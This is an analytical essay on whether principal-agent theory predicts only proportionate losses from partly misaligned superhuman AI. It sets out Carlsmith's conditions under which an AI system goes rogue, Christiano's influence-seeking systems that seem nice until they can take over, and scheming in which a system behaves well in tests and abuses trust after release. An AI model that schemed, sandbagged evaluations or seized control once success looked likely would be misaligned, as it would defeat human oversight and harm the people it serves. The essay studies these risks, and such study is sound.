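# Principal-agent theory and partly misaligned agents: why humans mostly shirk, and whether superhuman AI would

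## Delegation, shirking and betrayal

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting one person (the agent) to act in the interest of another (the principal) when the two want partly different things and the principal cannot fully see the agent's work. It arises between shareholders and managers, clients and lawyers, and employers and employees. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors would not watch over other people's money with the "anxious vigilance" of partners minding their own. Economists have studied the problem with formal models since about 1970. People who delegate usually lose something to slack, padding and self-serving choices, but they seldom lose everything.

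Some writers on artificial intelligence infer that AI systems with slightly wrong goals would behave much like mediocre employees and do their users only proportionate harm. Others object that employees behave tolerably because of their circumstances, such as supervisors who understand the work and courts that punish theft. Those circumstances may not hold for a superhuman agent, meaning an AI that is better than the best humans at nearly all relevant tasks, including planning and persuasion. The dispute is hard to follow without exact terms, because "misaligned", "shirking" and "proportionate" can each mean several things.

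### An owner and a contractor

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principal) engage another (the agent) to perform a service and delegate some decisions to the agent. Suppose the owner of a plot of land hires a contractor to build a house on it, and the contractor chooses the suppliers, directs the crews and pays the bills. The owner is the principal and the contractor is the agent. The finished house is worth $600,000 to the owner. Materials and labour cost $400,000 if bought well, and the contractor's fee is $50,000, so a perfectly faithful contractor would leave her $150,000 ahead.

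Her contractor is not perfectly faithful. He buys from a supplier who overcharges by $20,000 and gives him $8,000 of it. He also skips some site visits, which saves him trouble he values at $2,000 but leaves defects that lower the house's value by $5,000. The owner suspects something like this and spends $5,000 on an inspector, who finds nothing. She ends up $120,000 ahead. Her agency loss, the amount a principal loses compared with having a perfectly faithful agent, is $30,000. Jensen and Meckling would call the inspector's $5,000 a monitoring cost and the other $25,000 the "residual loss". Their total also includes bonding costs, such as a guarantee of completion that the contractor might buy to reassure her. They also count budget limits and pay rules as monitoring. Defining monitoring more narrowly, as anything that raises the chance that the principal learns what the agent did, keeps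 it separate from rewarding the agent.

The skipped visits are a hidden action, meaning behaviour by the agent that the principal cannot observe directly. The owner knows that contractors sometimes skip visits but cannot tell whether hers did. Unawareness is a different problem. An owner who has never heard that a builder can water down concrete will not ask an inspector to test for it.

The contractor's best alternative job that season was worth $50,000 to him. This is his outside option, the best an agent can get if it leaves or loses its place with the principal. His fee alone matches it. The $8,000 from the supplier and the $2,000 of saved trouble put him $10,000 above what the owner needed to offer to keep him, and this surplus is his agency rent.

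The rent is a third of the loss in this example, but the principal can lose even when the agent earns no rent. Carlier and Davidson first wrote in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) that agents inevitably extract rents. They changed the wording to "could" after a reader, Wei Dai, objected that competition between agents, or a take-it-or-leave-it offer from the principal, ought to drive the rent to zero. In the house example, an owner who expects the side payment and the skipped visits can offer a fee of $40,000. The contractor still accepts, since $40,000 plus his $10,000 of private gains equals his outside option. He then earns no rent, but the owner still pays for the overpriced materials, the defects and the inspector.

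According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written for the economics prize awarded to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, the tension in such contracts comes from a conflict of interests combined with actions that the principal cannot perfectly observe. An owner who could see every careless act could write a contract that made the contractor pay for it. This assumes enforceability, the ability of courts, police or other institutions to make an agent keep an agreement or answer for breaking it. A contractor whom no court could reach might empty the building account in full view of the owner, and seeing the theft would not get her money back.

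### What takes the place of wages

Carlier and Davidson expect AI systems to work for people by default, not for a salary. They doubt that this difference matters much to principal-agent models, since some other resource can stand in for money. They suggest compute, the processing capacity on which an AI system runs. If an AI agent managing an owner's project reserved more processing time than the job needed and used the surplus for its own purposes, the surplus would be its agency rent. Compute is an imperfect substitute for money, because an operator who switches a system off after each job makes it hard for that system to carry a rent forward, whereas a human contractor can save side payments.

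Trained goals can also replace wages. In a comment on Carlier and Davidson's essay, one reader proposed treating the "contract" with an AI system as a metaphor for the human directly setting the system's motivations. This changes the problem more deeply than a switch from dollars to compute. A bonus uses money to make a contractor care about results without changing his underlying wants, whereas training changes what the system wants. If training succeeds completely, no divergence remains for a bonus to correct, but if it succeeds only in part, the system pursues whatever goal it ended up with and the owner has no contract term to enforce.

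Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) note in *Teaming Up with AI* that developers can program or train an AI agent's objective, which gives them more control than an employer has over a person, but that it is less clear how such an agent responds to pay. They still recommend treating AI agents as if they maximised payment minus the cost of computing, which would lead the agents to cut corners as the contractor does. They concede that this assumption partly merges the agent with the company that sells it. As evidence, they cite the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, who traced a drop in its performance on complex tasks to two design changes: the model now decided how long to think, and a new effort setting defaulted to a middle level. Users got less work for their money, but people at the company chose those settings, so the episode is better evidence about a firm's incentives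 than about an AI system's goals.

The concept of hidden action applies more easily to AI agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons why an AI agent's supervisor knows less than the agent does. The agent has read material that the supervisor has not. Its behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical parameters whose joint effect is hard to interpret. And the agent may compose its explanation for a decision afterwards, separately from the reasoning that produced the decision.

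Partial misalignment means that the agent's goals overlap with the principal's without coinciding. The contractor wants the house to stand, if only for his reputation, but he also wants the supplier's $8,000. For AI systems, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) traces the standard case to an objective that its designers defined poorly or incompletely. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives a simple formal model, in which an AI agent splits a fixed capacity *A* between useful work *a* and an unauthorised task *b*, so that *A* = *a* + *b*. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and a proxy score that it earns through the unauthorised task. A coding agent, for instance, gets credit for passing a test today even if the software later loses the firm money. The proxy score grows with the logarithm of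 *b*, so each further unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the last, while every unit taken from useful work reduces profit. The agent therefore has reason to divert some of its capacity but not all of it. This result depends on the logarithmic curve and on the assumption that the agent chooses only how much capacity to divert.

Partial misalignment describes an agent's goals, which don't by themselves determine how it behaves. Depending on the circumstances, the same contractor, with the same fondness for money, may be scrupulous, pad his invoices or steal the building fund.

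### Shirking, theft, sabotage and betrayal

Researchers have classified bad conduct at work in several ways. Brehm and Gates, in *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, ask what leads American bureaucrats to work, shirk or sabotage. Robinson and Bennett (1995), in *A Typology of Deviant Workplace Behaviors*, classified misconduct by how serious it is and whether it is directed at people or at the organisation. Two of their four categories are production deviance and property deviance. Litzky, Eddleston and Kidder describe production deviance as failing to meet standards for the quality or quantity of work, and note that it counts as minor although it can cost an organisation a good deal.

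Whether the relationship survives matters most for the comparison with AI. Shirking is doing less or worse than agreed, or skimming a benefit, while staying in the relationship. The skipped site visits are shirking, and so is the supplier's side payment, which the contractor gets through decisions that the owner left to him. Theft is taking property that she never put at his disposal, as when he sells copper pipe from the site. Taking home half a box of the leftover tiles, which the owner would have thrown away, is more a perquisite than a theft, but ordering twenty extra boxes in order to have leftovers is theft. Petty theft that goes on for years still behaves much like shirking, because the amounts vary and the thief keeps turning up for work.

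Sabotage is acting to make the principal's project go worse, not just failing to make it go well. A contractor who lets the schedule slip because he prefers long lunches is shirking. If he lets it slip so that the owner will have to hire him for another season, the house is equally late, but he is committing sabotage because he intends the delay. The two cases differ in motive, which is the hardest thing for an observer to see. Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher whose essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* deals with AI systems that seek power, makes the same distinction for AI systems. He considers a system that does not try its hardest usually less worrying than one that has "gone rogue". But he counts underperformance as rogue behaviour when the system holds back to undermine an evaluation, leave a security hole or spoil a particular piece of safety research.

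Betrayal is a break with the principal in which the agent takes what it can or removes the principal's control. The contractor plainly betrays the owner if he withdraws the $400,000 building fund and leaves the country. In a harder case, he stays, remains cheerful and finishes the house, but gradually puts the permits, the supplier accounts and finally the title to the land in his own name. He never walks out, but he has betrayed the owner once she can no longer dismiss him or recover her property, whatever he builds afterwards.

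An agent can also use the small sums it takes to fund a later betrayal. Carlier and Davidson point out that agency rents concern working and shirking, so they would not include the harm if an agent used its earnings to buy a gun and later shot the principal. An economist who measured only the contractor's side payments would likewise miss any betrayal they funded.

### Three meanings of "proportionate"

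The claim that principals lose "only a proportionate amount" to misaligned agents has at least three readings, and evidence for one may not support another.

The loss plausibly grows in proportion to the divergence of interests where each decision matters a little and a bad one affects only itself. In such cases, a contractor who cares twice as much about side payments does about twice the damage. The relationship fails where a single neglected item supports the rest. For example, a contractor might share every one of the owner's wishes except that he does not care about drainage, which nobody will see. He is almost perfectly aligned by any count of shared goals, but because he neglects the drainage, the hillside behind the house gives way in the second winter.

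On another view, the loss grows in proportion to the value of the work. The owner lost $30,000 on a house worth $600,000, or 5 per cent, and would lose $300,000 on a $6 million apartment block. The economist Robin Hanson (2019) argues for this view in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. The absolute loss has no upper limit, but the owner of the apartment block still keeps 95 per cent of its value.

On the remaining reading, the agency loss never exceeds what the principal would gain by delegating to a perfectly faithful agent. Suppose the owner would make expensive mistakes if she managed the building work herself, and would come out $40,000 ahead. With a perfectly faithful contractor, she would come out $150,000 ahead, so she could gain up to $110,000 by delegating. As long as the agency loss is below $110,000, she does better with an unfaithful contractor than with none.

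A loss that is always the same percentage can still exceed the ceiling. If contractors always cost their clients 20 per cent of the value of a house, this owner loses $120,000 and keeps $30,000, less than the $40,000 she would have had on her own. Only the ceiling rules out the outcome that worries people about AI, in which those who delegate end up worse off than if they had never built the agent. The ceiling holds only if the principal can notice that delegating leaves her worse off and stop, and if the agent cannot reach what she owned before she delegated. A contractor with signing power over her land and savings can leave her with well under $40,000.

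### When betrayal pays

Carlsmith offers a framework for deciding when such a break would be rational from the agent's own point of view. The system must first be able to make plans and act on them coherently, and it must consider plans that involve going rogue. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period to win power and then use it. Carlsmith thinks AI companies are on course to build systems that meet these conditions, or come close to meeting them, because a useful assistant needs most of the same qualities. He finds it much less clear that such a system would also have sufficient reason to go rogue, and he faults earlier writing, including his own, for moving too quickly from "power would be useful to it" to "it will seize power".

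Carlsmith reduces the agent's choice to two options, the best rogue option and the best non-rogue one. The rogue option may succeed or fail. The choice then depends on four attitudes: how satisfied the agent is with the non-rogue option, how much it wants what success would bring (he calls this ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed (inhibition), and how much it dislikes a failed attempt (failure aversion).

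His example is an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system. She puts her chance of getting away with it at 50-50. If she succeeds, she will have about $10 million to spend in another country under another name, but she will have to lie and steal to get it. If she fails, she may just not get into the system, or the police may catch her. If she does nothing, she keeps her job, salary and ordinary life.

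Carlsmith gives this in words and a diagram. Put as an inequality, the betrayal condition is

*pG* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *S*

where *p* is the chance of success as the agent sees it, *G* the value of the pay-out, *F* the value of failing, *I* the aversion to the acts required and *S* the value of staying. All the values are the agent's own, on one common scale. When *G* is greater than *F*, the agent betrays once

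*p* > (*S* + *I* − *F*) / (*G* − *F*).

Carlsmith attaches no values to the terms, so the following numbers are purely illustrative and do not come from him. Let *G* = 4, *F* = −3, *I* = 0.5 and *S* = 1. At even odds the theft is worth 2 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0 to the employee, which is less than the 1 she gets by staying, and she stays. The threshold is 4.5/7, or about 0.64. Above it she steals. (The formula charges her the full *I* whether or not she succeeds, because she has to lie before she knows how things will end. If the aversion counted only in the successful cases, the threshold would be about 0.62.)

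Changing one term at a time shows what each safeguard does.

| Change | She betrays once *p* passes | Advantage of betrayal if success is certain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 2.5 |
| She likes her job more (*S* = 2) | 0.79 | 1.5 |
| Failure is much worse (*F* = −10) | 0.82 | 2.5 |
| She is more averse to stealing (*I* = 2) | 0.86 | 1 |
| The pay-out is larger (*G* = 8) | 0.41 | 6.5 |

Harsher punishment raises the threshold about as much as greater honesty does, but it doesn't change the last column, because an agent certain of success is never punished. Carlsmith makes this point about an AI system that could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Failure aversion no longer matters to such a system, and inhibition matters less because the system can look for a route that its scruples permit. Its choice then depends mainly on whether it prefers the pay-out to its best alternative.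 *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) assumes this extreme case. Its AI agent either confronts humanity or does not, and confrontation always succeeds but has a one-time cost *C* for the resources and disruption involved. In the notation above, *p* = 1 and *C* takes the place of *I*. The model represents an aligned agent as one for which *C* is far larger than any possible gain, so safety depends entirely on the size of *C*.

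In practice people work on several terms at once. Carlsmith distinguishes option control, which changes what the agent can do and what would result, from motivation control, which changes how the agent values those options and results. Societies limit crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. He expects a similar mixture to matter for AI systems, at least those short of full superintelligence.

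The inequality simplifies Carlsmith's framework, which does not suppose that an AI system calculates expected values strictly or has consistent preferences. He allows that an agent might enjoy the path or dislike the pay-out, and that some motives attach to the choice as a whole, as when a person refuses an option because choosing it would be greedy. The value of *p* can also be wrong, although in an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he assumed that the system sees a realistic chance of success and judges it reasonably well. An overconfident agent may betray too early and fail, which gives its principal a warning that a well-calibrated agent would not.

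### Degrees and a switch

Shirking is a matter of degree. In the standard model, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background paper describes it, the agent picks a level of effort from a continuous range, and more effort is harder on the agent and better for the principal. Small changes in circumstances then usually produce small changes in conduct. For example, the contractor skips fewer visits if the owner's inspector comes twice as often, and more if the inspector stops coming.

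Betrayal begins abruptly, once the chance of success passes a threshold. The employee's conduct need not change as her chance rises from 0.50 to 0.63, but at 0.65 she takes the $10 million. Partial betrayal is seldom stable, because an agent that betrays its principal gives up *S* however much it takes. It therefore has little reason to take only a small amount, unless a larger theft is easier to catch.

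A long record of modest losses is therefore weak evidence about betrayal. An owner whose contractor skimmed 5 per cent on each of ten houses has learned a good deal about his shirking, but not how close he was to the threshold for betrayal or whether the larger sums in the eleventh project will push him past it.

People differ in temperament, so contractors have different thresholds for betrayal. When betrayal becomes a little easier, a few more of them abscond, and an insurer's total losses across many contractors rise smoothly even though each contractor either absconds or does not. AI systems may vary less. Carlsmith notes that copies of one system are highly correlated in their alignment. Copies that weigh the terms the same way would reach their thresholds together, except where their circumstances give them different odds.

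## The argument that smarter agents will still shirk only in proportion

Robin Hanson made his case for proportionate losses in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a reply to the fear of an AI catastrophe held by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback. Hanson knew of nothing in the large literature on agency problems that supported Christiano's fear. He had earlier disputed a different fear, held by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a small AI project might improve itself and take over the world in a weekend, arguing that growth comes mostly from many small innovations.

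### Christiano's scenario

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described a slow failure and a sudden one that might result from it. He rejected the usual picture of a malicious AI system that takes its makers by surprise.

The slow failure happens because trial and error works well on goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly on goals that are hard to measure, such as helping Bob decide whether he ought to. Machine learning therefore improves the pursuit of measurable goals faster than the pursuit of what people want. A police force can reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and an investor's wealth on paper can grow while her control over it shrinks. At first, people notice such failures and fix the measures. As the world becomes more complex, this work becomes too hard for them, and they hand it to machines that also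 pursue measurable goals. Christiano expects people to keep getting richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

The sudden failure comes from systems that seek influence. Training tries out many possible systems and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would also score well, because a good score is a way to get it. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems, but he worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few would match the intended goal. He is somewhat reassured that training is gradual, so it might settle on roughly the right goals before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Influence-seeking systems are hard to remove once they exist, because favouring systems that seem nice gives them a reason to seem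 nice.

These systems make themselves useful until people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. At that point their incentives change. A war or a natural disaster might set off a cascade of failures, or military leaders might issue an order and find that nobody carries it out. The systems' goals have not changed, but their chance of success has passed the threshold in the betrayal condition.

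Christiano himself compared the early stages to corporate lobbying and to principal-agent problems in human institutions. Hanson took up the comparison.

### Hanson's premises

Hanson took Christiano to fear that more capable agents would extract so much, and serve people so badly, that people would be far worse off than before. He set aside an older worry, that AI systems might earn wages, save them and come to own most capital.

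Hanson countered this with his claim that when people get twice as much value from agents' work, they lose about twice as much to the agents, who gain about twice as much in rents. He calls this plausible and easy to believe but cites no measurement of it.

His next premise is that economists' models of agency problems usually assume agents who reason perfectly in every situation, and so are in effect infinitely smart, yet the models typically still give modest rents and losses. A small model from Rauba and colleagues shows how this happens. A mine owner cannot see whether her worker works hard. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work brings a good find two times in three, and slacking one time in three. On a flat wage the worker slacks, and the owner expects to make $1,000. If she instead pays $100 for each good find and nothing otherwise, that is just enough to make hard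 work worthwhile for the worker, and she expects to make about $1,433.

If the worker slacked, he would still collect the $100 a third of the time, so working hard must leave him about $33 ahead after subtracting the cost of his effort. That $33 is his agency rent and also the owner's agency loss, about 2 per cent of the $1,500 that the mine yields on average when he works hard. If every sum were ten times as large, including the cost of his effort, the loss would be too. The worker already calculates perfectly, so making him smarter changes nothing. But the model lets him choose only how hard to work, not whether to steal the gold.

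Hanson adds that researchers have not found smarter agents to be worse agents, other things equal. He lists factors they have found to make agency harder, including hidden actions and information, noisy results, impatience, risk aversion, unique agents, and agents who can easily coordinate. Some of these factors still matter for AI. Copies of one AI system can stand in for each other, which should help the principal, but they may also coordinate against her more easily.

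To make the point concrete, Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts that the child does worse on average by choosing a more capable agent, or when the whole pool of candidates becomes more capable, and he suspects the opposite. (Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied that advisers sometimes depose child rulers.)

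Hanson therefore concludes that anyone who thinks the human-AI case is radically different from other principal-agent relationships should give an argument for it. He notes that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent". He also holds that even if AI agency problems turn out to be severe, people should wait to work on them until they know more about the details.

### Growing richer and losing influence

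Christiano answered that Hanson had misidentified what humans would lose. He told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario does not need unusually large rents, because humans have been the only superpower on Earth and rents that go to AIs enrich a competitor. People may be wealthier than they would have been without AI, much as Americans gain from a richer China so long as the two countries do not fight. But they would still lose part of their share of influence over the future, and a conflict could leave them worse off in absolute terms.

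A made-up example shows how a steady, proportionate loss can have this effect. Suppose that people own wealth worth 100, which grows by 2 per cent a year because they spend most of what it earns. AI agents start with nothing. Each year they skim 1 per cent of people's wealth as rent, and they reinvest everything at 6 per cent. After 42 years the agents own as much as people do, although people are 2.3 times as rich as when they started. After 80 years people are almost five times as rich as at the start, but own only about 16 per cent of the total. If the agents skimmed half as much each year, they would catch up only about 15 years later.

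The result depends on agents that can own things, save much more than people do, and have some rent to save. Carlier and Davidson say that Hanson and Christiano agree that without rents, the wealth AI systems create would go to whoever owns the systems.

Hanson was not persuaded that this had been Christiano's point all along. He said people have long feared changes in relative wealth, whereas the essay focuses on manipulation and on measures that diverge from what people want, which are agency failures. Carlier and Davidson thought his reading of the essay reasonable. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, had also read the slow failure as a claim that life would get worse in absolute terms. He doubted that claim because people have relied on more and more proxies since the industrial revolution, and pursued them harder, yet life has improved.

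Hanson and Christiano also seem to want different things. Hanson has written elsewhere that people living among far more capable robots should care mainly that the robots obey the law and respect property. People could then live comfortably on a "retirement income" without being central to what happens. Someone who accepts that outcome can regard a fall in humans' share of influence as harmless, while Christiano counts it as a loss in itself.

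Even a comfortable retirement depends on lasting property rights, and Christiano told Hanson that these are not that secure, especially in space. He argued that people who were greatly outcompeted by AI systems could lose most of the resources beyond Earth without anyone taking what they already had. Hanson replied that nobody has defined rights in space because nobody can use them yet, and that people will work harder to define and protect them once they matter.

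In *The case for AI property rights*, the writer Guive Assadi has since offered a reason why AI systems might respect human property on Earth. He treats the existing system of ownership as a focal point, an arrangement that everyone keeps to because everyone expects the others to. AI systems that took property from humans would need a new arrangement, and any of them might fear being the next to lose out. The argument works only if they would lose more by switching than they would gain. Assadi names three arrangements they might switch to: property rights for a single superintelligence, for beings with superhuman ability to coordinate, or for AI systems alone. If one system quickly surpassed all of human civilisation, it would not need the existing economy, and there would be no other agents to draw lessons from the seizure. The argument is therefore reassuring only if there are many AI systems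 that need one another's trust and do not readily see humans as a separate case. The dispute is still going on, and a February 2026 interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, covers both the fear of being next and the case of British settlers and the Tasmanians.

Christiano also answered the story of the rich child, saying that she suffers when the king next door acquires much smarter advisers. Competition between the kingdoms then becomes too complex for her to follow, and she has to delegate more and more to her own advisers to keep up. Hanson asked for a model in which two competitors both lose when their pool of possible agents improves. Christiano did not supply one, but the mechanism is simple. A principal can limit her losses by refusing to delegate, but this protects a ruler much less if her neighbour delegates. She may be right to hire the advisers and still be worse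 off than when neither kingdom had them.

### Earning rents and using them

Carlier and Davidson examined the dispute in 2020 and concluded that agency theory gives little evidence for either side. Much of their argument is that economists' models cover how an agent earns rents but not how it uses them. An agent might use its rents to buy computer hardware, win over officials or start a conflict. The biggest losses in Christiano's scenario come when agents use their rents, so Hanson could be right about the size of the rents without making the scenario any less likely.

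The size of the rents still matters, because agents that earn none have nothing to accumulate. Carlier and Davidson expect it to depend on opposing forces. More complex and opaque tasks are harder to monitor and leave larger rents, so rents may grow as AI systems take on harder work. But copying an AI system is much easier than training another human expert, so competition between agents may keep their rents down. In 2020 they knew of no work on how much rent AI agents could extract. They also thought it unclear what an AI system needs in order to accumulate rents, and suggested studying slaves who earned rents, since people will own AI systems at first.

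Their other main complaint is that the models are brittle. Economists build each model around a particular relationship, and small changes in its assumptions can change the answer. Carlier and Davidson quote a contract theory textbook's admission that there are very few general results about the best contract, even for the basic problem of hidden effort. They therefore expect no general answer about how large AI agency rents will be. They found the models even less informative about an AI that harms people through an action nobody had thought of, since nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent.

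Hanson objected to this verdict. He said he had claimed only that the burden of argument lay with those who expected the AI case to be radically different, not that the literature was strong evidence against large rents. He added that thousands of critics reject economic theory because its conclusions are sensitive to unproven assumptions, an objection anyone could make to any theory in any field. Carlier and Davidson replied that they were not dismissing economic theory. They thought new agency models could help, and objected only to drawing conclusions from existing models of different situations.

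### Which premises survive

Hanson is right that an argument isn't refuted just because it has assumptions. A useful objection to a formula for the load on a bridge, for example, would be that it assumes steel when the bridge is wooden. Likewise, a critic of Hanson's inference has to name an assumption, show that the modest losses depend on it, and give a reason to think it fails for very capable AI agents.

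His premise about rational agents describes the models accurately, but he concludes more from it than it supports. In the gold mine example, perfect calculation does little harm because the worker can only choose how hard to work. We can't use the example to predict what happens if greater intelligence also lets an agent do new things, such as take the gold or the mine.

Researchers have not found that smarter agents are worse, but this is weak evidence because they have seldom modelled a principal much less capable than her agent. Everyday experience with clever employees is better evidence, though only about employees who are somewhat cleverer than their employers and subject to the same courts.

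The claim about scale is plausible for padded invoices and skipped site visits, but Hanson gives no reason to extend it to betrayal, where conduct changes abruptly once the odds are good enough. He can still fairly ask his critics for specifics. This has been useful, because they responded by naming particular differences, such as unenforceable contracts and agents that can depose their principals. Once they have named a difference, someone has to check whether it matters, and the size of the old literature doesn't settle that.

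The advice to wait has lost its force. Companies now run AI agents on real work, and researchers can study how those agents behave.

### Agency theory and AI agents in 2026

Researchers now apply the theory directly to AI agents, and some of their conclusions are more reassuring than others. Rauba and colleagues analyze scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of the people or systems it works for. They divide it into two standard categories, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard means hidden action, such as quietly working against instructions. Adverse selection involves traits that one side hides before the two make a deal, as when a dealer sells a bad used car as a good one. An AI system does this if it behaves well in tests to win trust, then abuses that trust after release. They conclude that scheming is a rational response to imperfect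 monitoring when goals conflict, so designers should change the rules by restricting what agents can bring about and rewarding honest disclosure.

This applies Hanson's theory without supporting his optimism. The buyer of a bad car usually loses part of its price, whereas the loss from an AI system that has won trust under false pretences depends on everything that trust lets it access. Calling both cases adverse selection correctly identifies the information problem but leaves out the size of the loss.

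Rauba and colleagues also defend the assumption that AI agents maximise something. They argue that it may fit AI agents better than it fits people, because developers train the agents to optimise objectives. But a system trained on an objective may not pursue it consistently, or respond to rewards as the mine worker does. An early experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023) had mixed results. Agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more to changes in what each side knew, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training.

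*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats this responsiveness as something to measure. Its premise is that a contract gives an agent an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can change in response. It reviews several recent contract models for AI, including one that removes a hidden-action problem in per-token pricing (a token is the unit of text a language model processes) and another that treats alignment as deterrence by a costly auditor. Most such models cover a single job, but *Incentive-Responsive Agents* considers personal assistants that serve someone for weeks, and treats the agent's memory, tenure and reputation as part of its contract.

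Loss can also arise where no interests conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve customer tickets quickly and closes them unresolved. The agent is following its written objective, but nobody can write down the principal's objective completely. An agent may also act on a web page that its principal never saw and would not have believed. Incentive pay, the usual remedy for a self-interested manager, does nothing about either problem. In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) also finds agency theory useful for identifying problems but doubts the standard remedies. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and that operate at great speed and scale.

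*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* is the most direct challenge to the argument that losses stay proportionate. In its model, each firm's AI agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. When agents divert capacity, firms demand less human labour and wages fall, so each remaining unit of useful AI work earns the firm more. The agents also value these earnings, so market prices restrain them. But diversion also raises the chance of a common disaster that destroys firms' income without affecting the agents' proxy scores. If agents expect a lot of diversion, they expect useful work to earn little, so they divert more themselves.

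With one set of parameters the model has three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity. The middle one is unstable. The chance of disaster in the model is about 14 per cent at the lowest level of diversion and nearly 99 per cent at the highest. If the agents' taste for the proxy score is a little more than 18 per cent stronger, only the high equilibrium remains. A small increase in misalignment can therefore make the loss much larger, even though no agent plans a betrayal.

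The example is deliberately extreme, with a disaster that destroys 99 per cent of output. When Gabor Pinter, the model's author, asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, their central estimates gave a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion. The model therefore does not predict a collapse, but it shows that competitive markets and rational agents are not enough to keep losses in proportion.

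### What the inference needs

Hanson's inference can carry over from human agents to superhuman ones only if most of these assumptions hold:

- The principal can decline to delegate without being ruined by rivals who do not, and the agent cannot reach what she keeps back.
- The agent wants rewards that the principal can give or withhold, or has scruples that restrain it without them.
- The principal, or someone she can trust, can judge the agent's work well enough to notice when it goes wrong.
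- The agent does better by keeping its place than by leaving, and some institution can hold it to its agreements.
- The agent cannot take over the principal's position, whether alone or together with other agents.
- Greater capability does not give the agent harmful options that the principal has never thought of.
- The agent's rents do not build up until they undermine the other conditions.

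## Why economic models give bounded losses, and when the bound fails

Hanson's claim that agency models usually give modest losses is easy to check, because the simplest models take only a few lines of algebra. Working through them also shows which assumptions keep the losses small.

### Paying for effort that nobody sees

An owner hires a consultant to win planning permission for an extension worth $100,000 to her. If he coasts, the application succeeds with probability *p*₀. If he works hard, at a cost to himself of *c*, the probability rises to *p*₁. The owner sees only whether the council approves. She can promise him a bonus *B* for success, but she cannot fine him for failure, because he has no savings to take. Economists call this restriction limited liability.

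The consultant works hard only if he expects to gain at least as much that way as by coasting:

*p*₁*B* − *c* ≥ *p*₀*B*, so *B* ≥ *c* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

At the smallest bonus that satisfies this, he is left with

*p*₁*B* − *c* = *p*₀*c* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

This is his agency rent, since he has no better offer and would have accepted anything above zero. If *c* is $6,000, *p*₀ is 0.5 and *p*₁ is 0.8, the bonus is $6,000/0.3 = $20,000. He expects to receive $16,000, of which $6,000 covers his effort and $10,000 is rent. Like the mine worker, he gets this rent because he might have won the bonus without trying.

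A fine would remove the rent. If the agent gained 10 for success and paid 10 for failure, the gap between the two would still be 20, but his expected pay would be only 8 − 2 = 6, exactly the cost of his effort. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) points out that a principal without the restriction could even sell the agent the whole project for slightly less than it should earn. The agent would then bear the full loss from his laziness. The paper rejects this solution as unrealistic, because a salesperson does not usually buy the company.

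The rent grows quickly when effort makes little difference to the result, but the owner's loss does not. The table varies the consultant's chance of winning without effort, holding *c* at 6, *p*₁ at 0.8 and the value of a success at 100.

| Chance of success if he coasts | Bonus needed | Rent if she pays it | Net value of his effort | Owner's agency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 54 | 2 |
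| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 24 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 42 | 4 | 4 |

In the last two rows, she is better off offering no bonus and letting him coast. She then loses the net value of his hard work. In every case, her loss is the smaller of that value and the rent, so it can never exceed the net value of the hard work.

Real consultants have more options than coasting or working hard. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) works through a case with three actions, in which the best contract leaves the principal 3.5 of the 4 units she would get from a faithful agent who charged only his costs. The guarantee weakens as the number of possible actions grows. *Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability* (Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues, 2016) compares what the principal and agent produce together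 under the principal's best contract with the most they could produce. Under fairly standard assumptions about effort and results, if the agent has *E* levels of effort, they produce at least 1/*E* of the maximum, and in the worst cases only that much. The guaranteed share is therefore a half with two levels of effort and 1 per cent with a hundred.

Balmaceda and colleagues also found a limit that does not depend on the number of levels. If the best outcome is *r* times as likely under the greatest effort as under the least, the maximum is at most 1 + ln *r* times what the contract achieves. For the consultant, *r* is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so he and the owner together lose at most about a third of the maximum. If the greatest effort made the best outcome a thousand times as likely, they could lose up to 87 per cent.

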